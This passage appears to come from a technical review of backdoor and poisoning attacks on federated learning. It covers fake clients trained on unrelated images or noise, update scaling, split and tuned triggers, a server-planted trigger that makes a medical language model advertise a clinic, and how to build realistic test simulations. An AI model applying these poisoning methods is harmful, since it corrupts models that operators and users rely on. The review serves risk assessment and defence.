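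Lv and colleagues found that when they held $\lambda$ fixed, the backdoor reduced accuracy by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on face recognition and 10.7 on traffic signs. They cut these losses to between one and two points by adjusting $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the backdoor lagged behind and lowering it when the model's outputs drifted. DarkFed, by contrast, kept $\lambda$ at 1 throughout and lost very little accuracy. Other settings may explain the difference, such as the learning rate or the number of layers trained (Lv and colleagues changed only the later layers). Anyone who simulates the attack and sees it fail would therefore need to try several settings before concluding that a model is safe.

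### Photographs and noise as shadow data

Li and colleagues first tested the objective on single models, without any averaging. They used three image classifiers: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs. For each one they tried all three image collections as shadow data, including the task's own images for comparison, and three kinds of random noise. In the noise images, every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1. "Wide" and "narrow" noise come from bell curves centred on 0.5, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, while uniform noise makes all values equally likely. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent:

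| Shadow data | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | GTSRB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2 / 100 | 79.0 / 100 | 93.2 / 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.1 / 100 | 79.1 / 100 | 93.1 / 100 |
| GTSRB | 88.9 / 99.8 | 78.5 / 100 | 93.3 / 100 |
| Wide noise | 88.9 / 98.4 | 78.1 / 96.7 | 93.1 / 99.4 |
| Uniform noise | 89.1 / 93.2 | 78.2 / 95.5 | 93.2 / 98.0 |
| Narrow noise | 89.0 / 79.6 | 78.2 / 75.3 | 92.6 / 83.5 |

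When the attacker had CIFAR-10 itself to train on, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 89.2%, and with substitute data it was at most 0.3 points lower. Real photographs from another domain also planted the backdoor almost perfectly. Only noise did clearly worse than CIFAR-10, and it weakened the backdoor far more than it reduced accuracy.

Li and colleagues, much like Lv and colleagues, argue that the copy stays accurate because it matches the original model's scores instead of learning hard labels, and that the link between trigger and target depends little on the images behind the trigger. The ImageNet comparison directly supports the first claim. The second holds well for real photographs but less well for noise, where the choice of background changed the ASR by about 20 points.

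They suspect that narrow noise does worst because its images vary too little. The results are consistent with this, since wide noise did best, uniform noise second best and narrow noise worst for all three models. But they don't confirm it, because only three kinds of noise were tested and these differ in more than their spread. A better test would vary the spread in small steps while keeping the shape of the distribution fixed.

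### Planting the backdoor through fake clients

In the federated version, each selected fake client computes its update by training on the shadow dataset with this objective. Li and colleagues also shaped these updates to resemble those of honest clients.

Like the example threat model, their simulation had 20 fake clients out of 100, with about four fakes among the 20 clients in each round. Traffic signs served as shadow data for the two CIFAR models, and CIFAR-100 for the traffic-sign model. They avoided using one CIFAR collection to attack the other because the two are so similar that the test would have been easier.

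The server used one of five rules. Besides FedAvg, norm clipping (another name for norm-bounding) and FoolsGold, these were FLAME and RFLBAT, which look for unusual updates. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran two attacks that train on real task data. Model replacement, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, enlarges the malicious update so that it dominates the average, and 3DFed is a later attack with several ways of avoiding defences. The ASRs on CIFAR-10 were:

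| Server rule | Model replacement (task data) | 3DFed (task data) | DarkFed (no task data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Norm clipping | 97.9% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| FLAME | 9.7% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| RFLBAT | 8.8% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| FoolsGold | 9.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Accuracy was between 89.5% and 90.3% in every case, compared with 90.2% for the model before the attack. DarkFed's ASR reached nearly 100% after about 20 rounds for the two CIFAR models and about ten for the traffic-sign model. The CIFAR models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the traffic-sign model lost between one and three.

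An attacker without task data did as well as one with it when both controlled the same number of clients. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of data, because the three attacks also differ in how they try to pass the server's checks. Model replacement has the right images but still fails against three of the rules, so its failures must come from the form of its updates.

The attack also worked with fewer fake clients. Under FLAME, when 5% of clients were fake, the ASR was 95.9% on CIFAR-10, 94.3% on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on traffic signs. At 10%, it was at least 97.8% on all three datasets. If the server again drew 20 of 100 clients per round, it would pick an average of one of the five fake clients per round, and none in 32% of rounds.

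In another CIFAR-10 test, the fake clients trained only on wide noise, with no photographs. Accuracy stayed around 90%, while the ASR approached 90%. The same noise had given an ASR of 98.4% on a single model, so poor shadow data seems to weaken the attack more when the server averages the malicious updates with honest ones.

### Limits of the DarkFed experiments

DarkFed makes up for the attacker's lack of task data, but it still needs many clients. Because model replacement and 3DFed fail against norm clipping when 1% of clients are malicious, Li and colleagues added fake clients until the attacker controlled 20% of the total. In a system with a million genuine clients, even a 5% share would require about 53,000 fake ones. The threat therefore depends on whether the operator's admission controls would let that many in.

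DarkFed reports no results below 5%. The attack might still work at 1% or 0.1%, but there is little reason to assume so, because attacks with better data failed.

The simulations also began with a pre-trained model already close to its final accuracy. Li and colleagues consider this sufficient because an attacker can plant the backdoor late in training. That is reasonable if the fake clients can stay in the system until then, but the results may not apply to earlier rounds. Output matching preserves the current model's outputs, including the many errors of a half-trained model. Four fake clients among 20 equally weighted ones would contribute nothing to the main task and could noticeably slow its progress. Honest updates also tend to be larger early on, so they might overwrite more of the backdoor. The simulations did not continue honest training after the fake clients had stopped.

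A smaller problem is how Li and colleagues calculated the ASR. They did not exclude test images that already belonged to the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so these images make up a tenth of the test set. If the reported rate is $r$, the rate under the usual definition is at least

$$\frac{r - 0.1}{0.9}$$

At most, this lowers DarkFed's average on CIFAR-10 from 98.9% to 98.8% and a reported 90% to 88.9%, so the main conclusions don't change. The correction matters more for low numbers. Without it, a clean CIFAR-10 model already had an "ASR" of 8.8%, so the rates of 9% to 10% for model replacement in the table above mean that the attack failed completely.

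The 1% experiments do not fit this method of counting. Their reported ASR is about 0.5%, whereas a failed attack on CIFAR-10 should score around 9% if the target class is included. Either number indicates failure, but Li and colleagues presumably counted differently in these experiments, so their ASR is not directly comparable with the other results.

### Generating data for the attack

An attacker may gain little by generating images that resemble the task data, since unrelated images work so well. Lv and colleagues compared their method with the Trojaning Attack, which reconstructs training-like images from the model itself. On a face-recognition model, unrelated images gave an accuracy of 76.9% and an ASR of 96.9%, and reconstructed images gave 75.4% and 95.5%. The reconstruction alone took 5,000 minutes, while the whole attack with unrelated images took 14. The times were measured on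 different computers, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

An attacker can even plant a backdoor without training images. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a method that does this by directly changing a few of a classifier's parameters, with an ASR of 100%. The method applies to a complete classifier that the attacker can edit, but a federated client can only propose changes, which the server averages with those from other clients. The single-client test by Sun and colleagues showed how badly averaging can weaken this kind of edit.

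An attacker who already holds some real data can also generate data to supply fake clients. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, malicious clients produce training images for the extra identities they create. To make the global model classify ones as sevens, a malicious client first trains a separate model on data in which ones are labelled "seven". It then takes real images of sevens and alters them until training on them pushes the global model towards that separate model. The altered images keep their correct label, and the extra identities train on them in the normal way.

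The simulation had 50 original clients, 20 of them malicious. Each malicious client created five extra identities, so the attacker controlled 120 of 150 participants. When clients held very different data, the final model misclassified images from the attacked class 92% of the time on handwritten digits, 80% on pictures of clothing and 64% on CIFAR-10.

These figures are weak evidence about the data-free threat. The images come from real task data, the attacker has an overwhelming majority, and there is no trigger, since the model misclassifies every image of one class. Testing accuracy separately for each class would reveal that failure but not a backdoor.

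Generated data can also carry a backdoor to honest clients. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) considers systems whose clients use different kinds of model and exchange what they have learned through a shared public dataset. If a large pre-trained model generates that dataset, an attacker who has tampered with the model can spread a backdoor through the data. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such an attacker doesn't need to fully control any client or participate continuously in training. Controls on who may join would not help, so an operator that uses synthetic data should also consider its source.

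### Later work and language models

There seems to be no independent replication of DarkFed, and no later attack that uses clients without task data to plant a backdoor. Defence papers such as *MARS* (2025) and *FedBAP* (2025) cite it, but the only evidence for its success rates is still the original experiments. More recent attacks use parts of the idea under different assumptions.

The closest use of unrelated images is in ShadowFPT. Zhai and colleagues attack a system whose clients share CLIP, a large model that links images and text, and train only a small set of added parameters called a prompt. One of the 20 clients is malicious and optimises a trigger before federated training begins. For this step, unrelated photographs worked at least as well as the client's own task images. Averaged over three datasets and three types of prompt, the ASR was 97.7% with photographs from 100 randomly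 chosen ImageNet classes and 95.6% with the task images.

On one dataset, the prepared trigger reached an ASR of about 50% even when the client did not poison its training. The full attack reached 90%, but it also needs the client's own labelled data, so a fake client could not carry it out.

The best evidence that output matching works for text is the film-review experiment by Lv and colleagues, which used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a two-label classifier. A modern language model writes whole responses, so the attacker must preserve much more than the choice of a label.

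Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, studied such a model in a federated system for medical questions. The attacker is the server, which wants the model to recommend a particular clinic whenever a trigger phrase appears. Before releasing the final model, the server trains it on 200 question-and-answer pairs, a tenth of which contain the trigger. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10:

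| Source of the 200 pairs | Quality on ordinary questions | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.7 | – |
| Written by a language model | 4.7 | 93% |
| A different public medical dataset | 5.8 | 32% |
| The clients' own data | 7.5 | 95% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that an effective attack needs data like the clients' own. This does not necessarily contradict DarkFed, because the server in this experiment used ordinary training, with nothing to keep the model's outputs close to the old ones. The loss of quality with synthetic text therefore resembles what happened to the ImageNet models without output matching. The low ASR with public data is harder to explain this way. The attack's goal may be the reason, because working an advertisement naturally into an answer is harder than producing one fixed label.

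In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the server recovers some of the words in the clients' training text from the updates they send, and a language model turns these words into new questions and answers. On the same medical task, the attack reached an ASR of 95% and a quality rating of 7.4 on ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues call it data-free because the server never receives the clients' files, although it extracts part of their contents. A fake client could not recover words this way because it never sees other clients' individual updates.

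According to *FedGraph* (2026), a defence for federated training of large language models, researchers have done little work on backdoors in this setting. Its tests use adapted versions of existing data-poisoning attacks. No one has yet tested whether fake clients could use output matching to plant a backdoor in a large language model.

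## How much a few malicious clients can change

A fake client's update can contain a complete backdoor and still barely change the global model, because the server averages it with the honest clients' updates. DarkFed overcame this dilution with about four fake clients among the 20 in each round. An attacker with fewer clients can enlarge the update, send it in many rounds, or choose a trigger that requires less change to the model.

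### Dilution

Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, which the attacker must raise from 0.50 to 0.60. (A real backdoor involves many weights, but the same arithmetic applies to each.) The server picks ten clients and averages their updates equally. The one malicious client sends a change of +0.10, and the nine honest changes to this weight cancel out. The average is +0.01, so the weight rises only to 0.51. With 1,000 clients in the round, it would rise to 0.5001. In general, one update among $m$ moves the global model by $1/m$ of the update's size.

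Honest training can also undo the small change that remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a single client train on poisoned images and send the resulting update once, without scaling it up, and the backdoor failed. They found that averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution and that the global model soon loses the rest, so an attacker who relies on ordinary data poisoning has to take part often.

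### Model replacement

Their alternative, called model replacement, enlarges the update to offset the averaging. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to adopt. The attacker sends $\gamma(X - G_t)$ instead of $X - G_t$, and the new global model is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\gamma}{m}(X - G_t) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k$$

If $\gamma = m$, the first two terms add up to $X$. In the example, the client sends +1.00 instead of +0.10, the average is +0.10, and the weight reaches 0.60 in one round. The honest updates still add their own average, but that average is small near the end of training, when the honest updates mostly cancel out.

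The factor by which an attacker must enlarge its update depends on how the server combines updates. When the server weights clients by their amount of data, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor as the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's number. A client with a quarter of the examples needs a factor of four, and one that overstates how many examples it has can use a smaller factor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, the factor was 100 because ten clients took part in each round and the server applied a tenth of their average change.

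One enlarged update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. In a longer test on CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. The difference was greater for a word-prediction model trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. An attacker with 0.01% of the clients (about eight) achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds, while data poisoning required 2.5% (about 2,100) for a similar effect. With eight, the server would select a malicious client only about once in the 100 rounds.

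Enlarging the update makes this attack powerful but also easy to notice. A server can measure an update's norm, which is its length when we treat all the weight changes as one vector. If honest updates and $X - G_t$ all have a norm of about 1, an update enlarged tenfold has a norm of about 10. A server that shrinks every update to a norm of at most 1 turns the enlarged update back into $X - G_t$, which then has a weight of only one tenth in the average.

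How much a malicious update stands out depends partly on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word and enlarged each update 80 times. The resulting norms were 37 for "amazing", 53 for "delicious" and 90 for "palatable", which is much rarer in the training text. A common word requires a smaller change because the model already predicts it fairly often.

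Model replacement can also cause a jump in accuracy. In one test in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on ordinary inputs rose from 39% to 74% in a single round. An operator who plots accuracy by round would notice the jump, even though it is an improvement.

Researchers disagree about how practical the method is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that honest updates vary too much for a server to reject all unusual ones, and that secure aggregation prevents it from inspecting updates at all. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) argues that privacy mechanisms make enlargement difficult in practice. In its tests, enlargement by factors of 5 and 10 raised the ASR only slightly and lowered accuracy. The gain may have been small because the ordinary attack already succeeded, leaving little room for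 improvement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also considers model replacement less realistic than sending backdoored updates over many rounds.

Lacking task data makes the attack harder still, because the server adopts all of $X$, including any errors it makes on ordinary inputs. When the trigger was a pattern of pixels, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 ordinary images to train $X$, while each client in their simulation normally trained on 640. With fewer images, the model assigned most inputs to the target label, with or without the trigger. A fake client has no such images, so it would have to preserve accuracy in another way, such as DarkFed's output matching.

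### Repeated small updates

An attacker can avoid oversized updates by sending $X - G_t$ at its natural size whenever the server selects a malicious client. If the honest updates cancel out, each such update covers $1/m$ of the remaining distance to $X$. After $k$ of them, the share of the distance still left is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

With ten clients per round, five malicious updates cover 41% of the distance and 22 cover 90%. With 1,000 clients per round, covering 90% takes about 2,300 malicious updates. Progress is faster when several attackers take part in the same round. Four malicious clients out of ten cover 40% of the distance in one round and 92% in five.

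This calculation is only a rough guide. It overstates the attacker's progress because it ignores honest training, which can pull the model back between malicious updates. But the attacker may not need to replace the model completely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that model replacement still gave high backdoor accuracy when the scaling factor was too small for full replacement.

### Adding attackers or splitting the trigger

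If repetition matters, several malicious clients should do better than one because the server selects them more often. The influential distributed backdoor attack (DBA) seemed to show another advantage of using several clients. It splits a trigger into pieces and has each malicious client train on one piece. In the original experiments, four clients with one piece each did better than one client with the whole trigger, and later researchers attributed this to the splitting.

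In their critical review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out that this comparison changes both whether the trigger is split and the number of attackers, which is four times as high in the split attack. None of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors they reviewed compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers.

They then made the comparison themselves in 875 simulated training runs. The main experiment had 100 clients, ten of them drawn per round. It tested three versions of the attack: one client with the whole trigger, four clients with the whole trigger, and the same four with one piece each. Within each comparison, the versions shared the same starting model, division of data and sequence of client selections. The trigger was four short bars in a corner of the image, and the attackers did not enlarge their updates.

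Each attack lasted 200 rounds, so the server selected a lone attacker about 20 times and members of a group of four about 80 times in total. The table shows the ASR at the end of the attack, averaged over five repetitions. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Images and network | One client, whole trigger | Four clients, whole trigger | Four clients, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
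| MNIST, simple network | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 64% | 98% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 30% | 94% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52% | 87% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46% | 81% | 75% |

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every repetition of every configuration. The average gains ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest came from a test with 14 attackers, and the gain with four attackers was at most 64.6 points.

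Splitting the trigger had a smaller and less consistent effect. The two large losses in the table arose because Lian and colleagues chose the length of the attackers' local training to suit the whole trigger. When they tuned both versions equally, the split trigger did slightly better on those two tasks. Across all equally tuned comparisons, splitting changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting helped most when the pieces were far apart, in the four corners of the image.

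Four attackers hold different data from a single attacker and also send more updates. A separate CIFAR-10 test by Lian and colleagues helps separate these two effects. Four attackers each sent one enlarged update, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and were compared with a single attacker who sent all four. Right after the last update, the single attacker was 3.5 points ahead of the group, but after 100 rounds of honest training it was 6.1 points behind. A lone attacker who sent only one update was 22.8 points behind the group by then. Most of the group's advantage therefore came from sending four updates rather than from having four different clients. The test used only one dataset and one network, so the exact gap may differ elsewhere.

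The timing of the updates matters too. In another version of the main experiment, the attackers took part in every round for 20 rounds, which gave them the same expected number of updates in a tenth of the time. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a lone attacker reached an ASR of 74% instead of 52%, presumably because honest training had less time to undo each update. This advantage had disappeared after 100 honest rounds.

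The attackers in these experiments all held real task data, but the results suggest that fake clients help an attacker mainly by increasing the number of malicious updates that reach aggregation. An attacker with 20 fake clients can give them all the same simple trigger and expect most of the benefit. Counting suspicious accounts is therefore not enough for the operator, because a single account can send many updates. In a network of ten hospitals that all train in every round, one malicious hospital would send 200 updates in 200 rounds, compared with about 80 from the four attackers in the simulation. Each update would make up a tenth of the average, as in the simulation.

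### One client with a tuned trigger

An attacker can also make each update more effective by improving the trigger. DOPA, the attack by Qin and colleagues, does this with one malicious client out of 100, and the server selects that client about five times in 50 rounds.

The malicious client first makes several copies of the global model, three by default. It trains each on a different part of its local data and at a different learning rate, so that the copies differ as real clients' models would. It then adjusts the colours of a small patch until the patch pushes all the copies towards the target label. A trigger that works on several different models should be more likely to keep working as the global model changes. Finally, the client adds the patch to some of its images, relabels them, trains on them and sends the update.

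Qin and colleagues tested DOPA against plain FedAvg and 12 defences, starting from an already trained model. The table shows the average ASR over the ten rounds after the attack for FedAvg and five of the defences. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from trusted data. Tiny-ImageNet is the harder task.

| Server rule | CIFAR-10, mildly different client data | CIFAR-10, very different client data | Tiny-ImageNet |
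|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Median | 100% | 76% | 20% |
| FLAME | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| FLTrust | 46% | 38% | 99% |
| Krum | 43% | 47% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 70% and 100% for ten of the 12 defences, whether client data differed mildly or strongly. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR exceeded 80% for seven. Under most rules, main-task accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point.

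An attack's success depends on what the malicious updates contain as well as how many there are. With the same single client on CIFAR-10, an older attack, Neurotoxin, reached an ASR of only about 1% against FedAvg. Another attack, A3FL, which also tunes its trigger, reached 99% when data differed mildly between clients but only 17% when it differed strongly.

However, part of DOPA's success on CIFAR-10 comes from the trigger itself rather than from a backdoor. Under Krum, Qin and colleagues noticed that the ASR could reach 40% to 50% even when the server had rejected every malicious update. They then applied a tuned trigger to a model trained entirely by honest clients and measured an ASR of 50.4%. The trigger had become an adversarial pattern, an input that fools a model nobody has tampered with. The results for Krum and FLTrust on CIFAR-10 are all below this level, so they give no evidence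 that the attack planted a backdoor. The results near 100% do show an effect of the malicious updates, but the trigger alone could account for about half of that rate.

The evidence from Tiny-ImageNet is clearer because the ASR under Krum was only 0.9%, which suggests that the trigger had little effect by itself. The 78% ASR under FedAvg must then come mostly from about five malicious updates, each of which was one of ten updates in its round. Qin and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so it is unclear how much the result depends on when the server selected the attacker.

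DOPA is evidence that one malicious client can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it relies on the client's own task data throughout, so it doesn't show that an attacker can do this without data.

### Attacks by 1% of clients or fewer

Many simulations have too few clients to test a malicious share below 1%, since one client in 100 is already 1%. Lai and colleagues used larger populations, with 5,600 clients holding Twitter posts labelled by sentiment and 3,400 holding handwritten characters from FEMNIST. Each client had a 1% chance of selection per round, and the attacker controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of all clients.

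In the CollaPois attack, the compromised clients pool their data and train one backdoored model, $X$. Each selected client then sends the difference $X - G_t$ multiplied by a random number between 0.9 and 1. This is close to the backdoor version that Cao and Gong suggested for their own attack, except that CollaPois trains $X$ on real task data and does not greatly enlarge the updates.

Lai and colleagues argue that few attackers are enough when clients hold very different data. Honest updates then point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the malicious ones all point towards $X$. They derive a minimum share of compromised clients for moving the global model towards $X$ in one round, in the worst case where honest updates pull the other way:

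$$\frac{|C|}{|N|} \ge \frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{a + b + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of compromised clients, $|N|$ is the total number of clients, and the random multiplier lies between $a$ and $b$. The angle between an honest update and the combined malicious one has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in radians. The required share of compromised clients falls as honest updates scatter more widely.

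The formula is unreliable when it predicts that very few attackers are enough. Its derivation replaces the cosine of each angle $\beta$ with $1 - \beta^2/2$, which is accurate for small angles but reaches zero at 81° instead of 90°. If all honest updates lie at 81°, the formula gives a minimum of zero. With the true cosine and multipliers between 0.9 and 1, the same derivation gives about 14%. Evidence that very small groups of attackers can succeed therefore has to come from the experiments.

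With 1% of clients compromised, CollaPois reached an average ASR of about 80% or more. The ASR varied only modestly with differences in client data, from 80% when clients' data were most alike to 83% when they differed most. On the Twitter posts, CollaPois's ASR was 26% higher than that of ordinary data poisoning, the best of the earlier attacks.

Lai and colleagues report an average ASR of 86% with 0.5% of clients compromised and 75% with 0.1%, but these figures cover only the most affected quarter of honest clients. In one FEMNIST test, the ASR was 98% for the most affected 1% of clients and 32% for the least affected half, and the overall ASR works out to about 47%.

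The way Lai and colleagues chose the most affected clients may also inflate the figures. They ranked clients by the sum of ordinary accuracy and ASR, and their formula for ASR does not exclude inputs that truly belong to the target class. A client whose posts nearly all have the target label would therefore score high on both measures even with a clean model. Such clients are common when data differ strongly between clients, and the Twitter task has only two labels. The same measure applies to every attack, so CollaPois's lead over data poisoning still counts as evidence, but the absolute figures for 0.1% and 0.5% are much weaker evidence. For FEMNIST, Lai and colleagues also give 0.5% of 3,400 clients as seven, when it should be 17.

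### Few clients without task data

No published attack seems to have planted a backdoor while controlling at most 1% of clients, under random participation and without task data. DarkFed uses no task data, but its smallest test had five fake clients among 100. DOPA and CollaPois need few malicious clients but train on real task data.

Two other attacks also use a single malicious client, but that client takes part in every round, which an attacker in a large system could not expect. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the client used only unrelated photographs, and the attack worked well with only one of two triggers. In ShadowFPT, by Zhai and colleagues, the client can prepare its trigger on public images but still needs its own labelled data, and it sends an update in all 20 rounds.

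The missing combination of data-free training and model replacement may still work against an unprotected server. The arithmetic of model replacement doesn't depend on how the attacker trained $X$, and DarkFed's tests on single models produced accurate backdoored classifiers from unrelated photographs. If a fake client enlarged the update from such a model late in training, one round of plain FedAvg should replace most of the global model with it. If the server limited the size of updates, the attacker would have to be selected repeatedly. Both predictions are easy to test by simulating one fake client with and without the limit.

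## Setting up a test that measures the real risk

A simulation can make an attack look more dangerous than it is if the tester lets the attacker take part too often or defines success too loosely, and less dangerous if the tester tunes the attack badly. To find out whether fake clients could plant a backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier, the carmaker needs a simulation that resembles its real system, along with comparison runs in which nobody poisons the model.

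### Clients, rounds and repetitions

The simulated server should draw as many clients per round as the real one, or as many as the computing budget allows, because this number sets the weight of each update. Many studies use far smaller systems. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), only 24% of the works it surveyed used a cross-device setting. In the paper's large test on Stack Overflow posts, an attack had no effect even when the server simply averaged the updates.

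The server should also select malicious clients by the same random draw as honest ones. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and training conditions, with every client taking part in every round. Full participation suits a small network of hospitals, but it would greatly exaggerate what one car among a million can do. Readers often cannot tell how a study selected its attackers. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that test DBA, the split-trigger attack, and found that eight did not specify whether attackers were selected at random or deliberately placed in rounds. Testers should therefore log how many malicious updates reach aggregation.

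Client data should be non-IID. If the data already have natural owners, as the images from each car do, the tester can keep that division. Otherwise, testers usually draw each client's share of the classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are. A very large $\alpha$ gives all clients the same mix, while a small one leaves most clients with only a few classes. The benchmarks by Lian and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both use $\alpha = 0.5$.

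*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, provides a useful model for the timing of the attack. In its main image tests, the attacker controls 10% of the clients, all of which hold real task data, and the server selects clients at random. The attack begins once the model has converged, which takes 2,000 honest rounds for CIFAR-10. During the next 300 rounds, each selected malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. Another 300 rounds of honest training follow.

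The honest rounds at the end are essential because you can't tell how long a backdoor will last from an ASR measured while the attacker is still sending updates. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found that 12 reported no such rounds.

Finally, the tester should repeat everything with several random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a simulation, including how the data is divided and which clients are selected. Lian and colleagues used one seed to tune the attack and five others for the results, and they fixed the settings of their main experiment before running those five. For each seed, the attack run and its comparison run should use the same data and client selections, so that luck affects both equally.

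Five seeds are still few. If an attack had no effect, and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five differences would have the same sign in 6.25% of experiments. With six seeds, this falls to 3.1%. The tester should also report each seed separately, because some attacks either succeed or fail completely. An average ASR of 50% might come from runs that were all near 50%, or from some near zero and others near 100%.

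Rare attackers need more repetitions or longer runs, because the server may select them only a few times or not at all.

### Two controls without poisoning

A run without the attack shows how accurate the model would have been. Its settings must match those of the attacked run, including the aggregation rule, since a robust rule can lower accuracy by itself. To test a defence on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues first train the converged model under that defence for 300 honest rounds, so that it adjusts before the attack begins.

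Fake clients complicate this control because they have no task data and cannot train honestly. If four of 20 selected clients are fake and send updates of zero, the average update shrinks by a fifth, which may slow training even without a backdoor. It is therefore useful to add a run in which the fake clients send zeros. If the attacked run loses more accuracy than this one, the extra loss must come from the content of the malicious updates.

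The other essential control is a run with the trigger but no poisoning. The tester trains the model honestly, adds the trigger to test images and measures the ASR. The ASR should be close to zero for a plain yellow square, but it can be very high for a trigger that the attacker has optimised. Dao and colleagues observed an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. They explain that the optimised trigger resembles natural features of the target class, so an honest model already responds to it. DOPA's tuned trigger had the same problem.

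Suppose the ASR is 60% in this control and 95% after the attack. Only the 35 percentage points that the malicious updates added are evidence of a backdoor. The other 60 still matter to anyone who relies on the model, but better screening of clients or updates would not remove them.

A fair comparison requires the tester to optimise the control's trigger too, against the honestly trained model and with the same data and effort as in the attack. Reusing a trigger tuned to the poisoned model could make the control's ASR too low and so overstate the backdoor's contribution.

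### Ideal and practical conditions

Chen and colleagues built a testing library called TFLlib to find out how much the usual assumptions exaggerate the danger. They describe three gaps between research and practice:

- **Threat model.** Studies often force attackers into every round, give them 20% to 50% of the clients, or let them see honest clients' updates.
- **Test conditions.** Many tests use simple image datasets and identical, reliable clients, or aggregation methods that few real platforms use.
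- **Measures.** Studies often report only the ASR in the last round, which ignores how much it fluctuates and what the attack does to accuracy.

Two calculations illustrate the first gap. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control 71 of them to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The exact number is 69 if the server never draws the same client twice in one round. They also calculate that an attack has a 0.001% chance of lasting five consecutive rounds. That is correct for the chance that one particular client is drawn in all five rounds, but an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has about a 13% chance of having at least one drawn in each of the five.

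TFLlib simulates 100 clients, and the server selects ten of them each round. Training lasts 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tables, always with FedAvg and no additional defence. The main experiments test up to six backdoor attacks on six datasets, with 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of clients malicious.

In the ideal setting, all clients have similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.9$ divides the data, some clients train less than others, and some updates fail to reach the server. The handwriting dataset, FEMNIST, keeps its natural division by writer in both settings.

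Under ideal conditions, several attacks had an ASR close to 100% on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, results depended much more on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack that used rare inputs as triggers still worked at every share of malicious clients, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse. Several attacks still had a high ASR on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. The ASR sometimes fell as the share of malicious clients rose.

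DBA's result on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, shows why tests should report accuracy alongside every ASR. At one share of malicious clients, DBA reached a high ASR, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed. A model that gives every input the target label has an ASR of 100%, but it is useless as a classifier and easy to notice.

These results support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that idealised tests overstate the risk, but don't show which assumption inflates it most. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the weaker attacks to random participation, yet the two settings, as they define them, differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections. Model replacement's poor results are also hard to interpret because the attack depends on enlarging the update, which they exclude from their practical threat model, and they don't state the scaling factor they used.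 Even their practical range starts at 1% malicious clients, ten times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for compromised devices.

### Averaging over the last tenth of the attack

To replace the last-round ASR, Chen and colleagues use its average and spread over the last tenth of training. If $R$ is the set of those rounds and $\text{ASR}_t$ is the ASR after round $t$, the two measures are

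$$\mu = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\text{ASR}_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}(\text{ASR}_t - \mu)^2}$$

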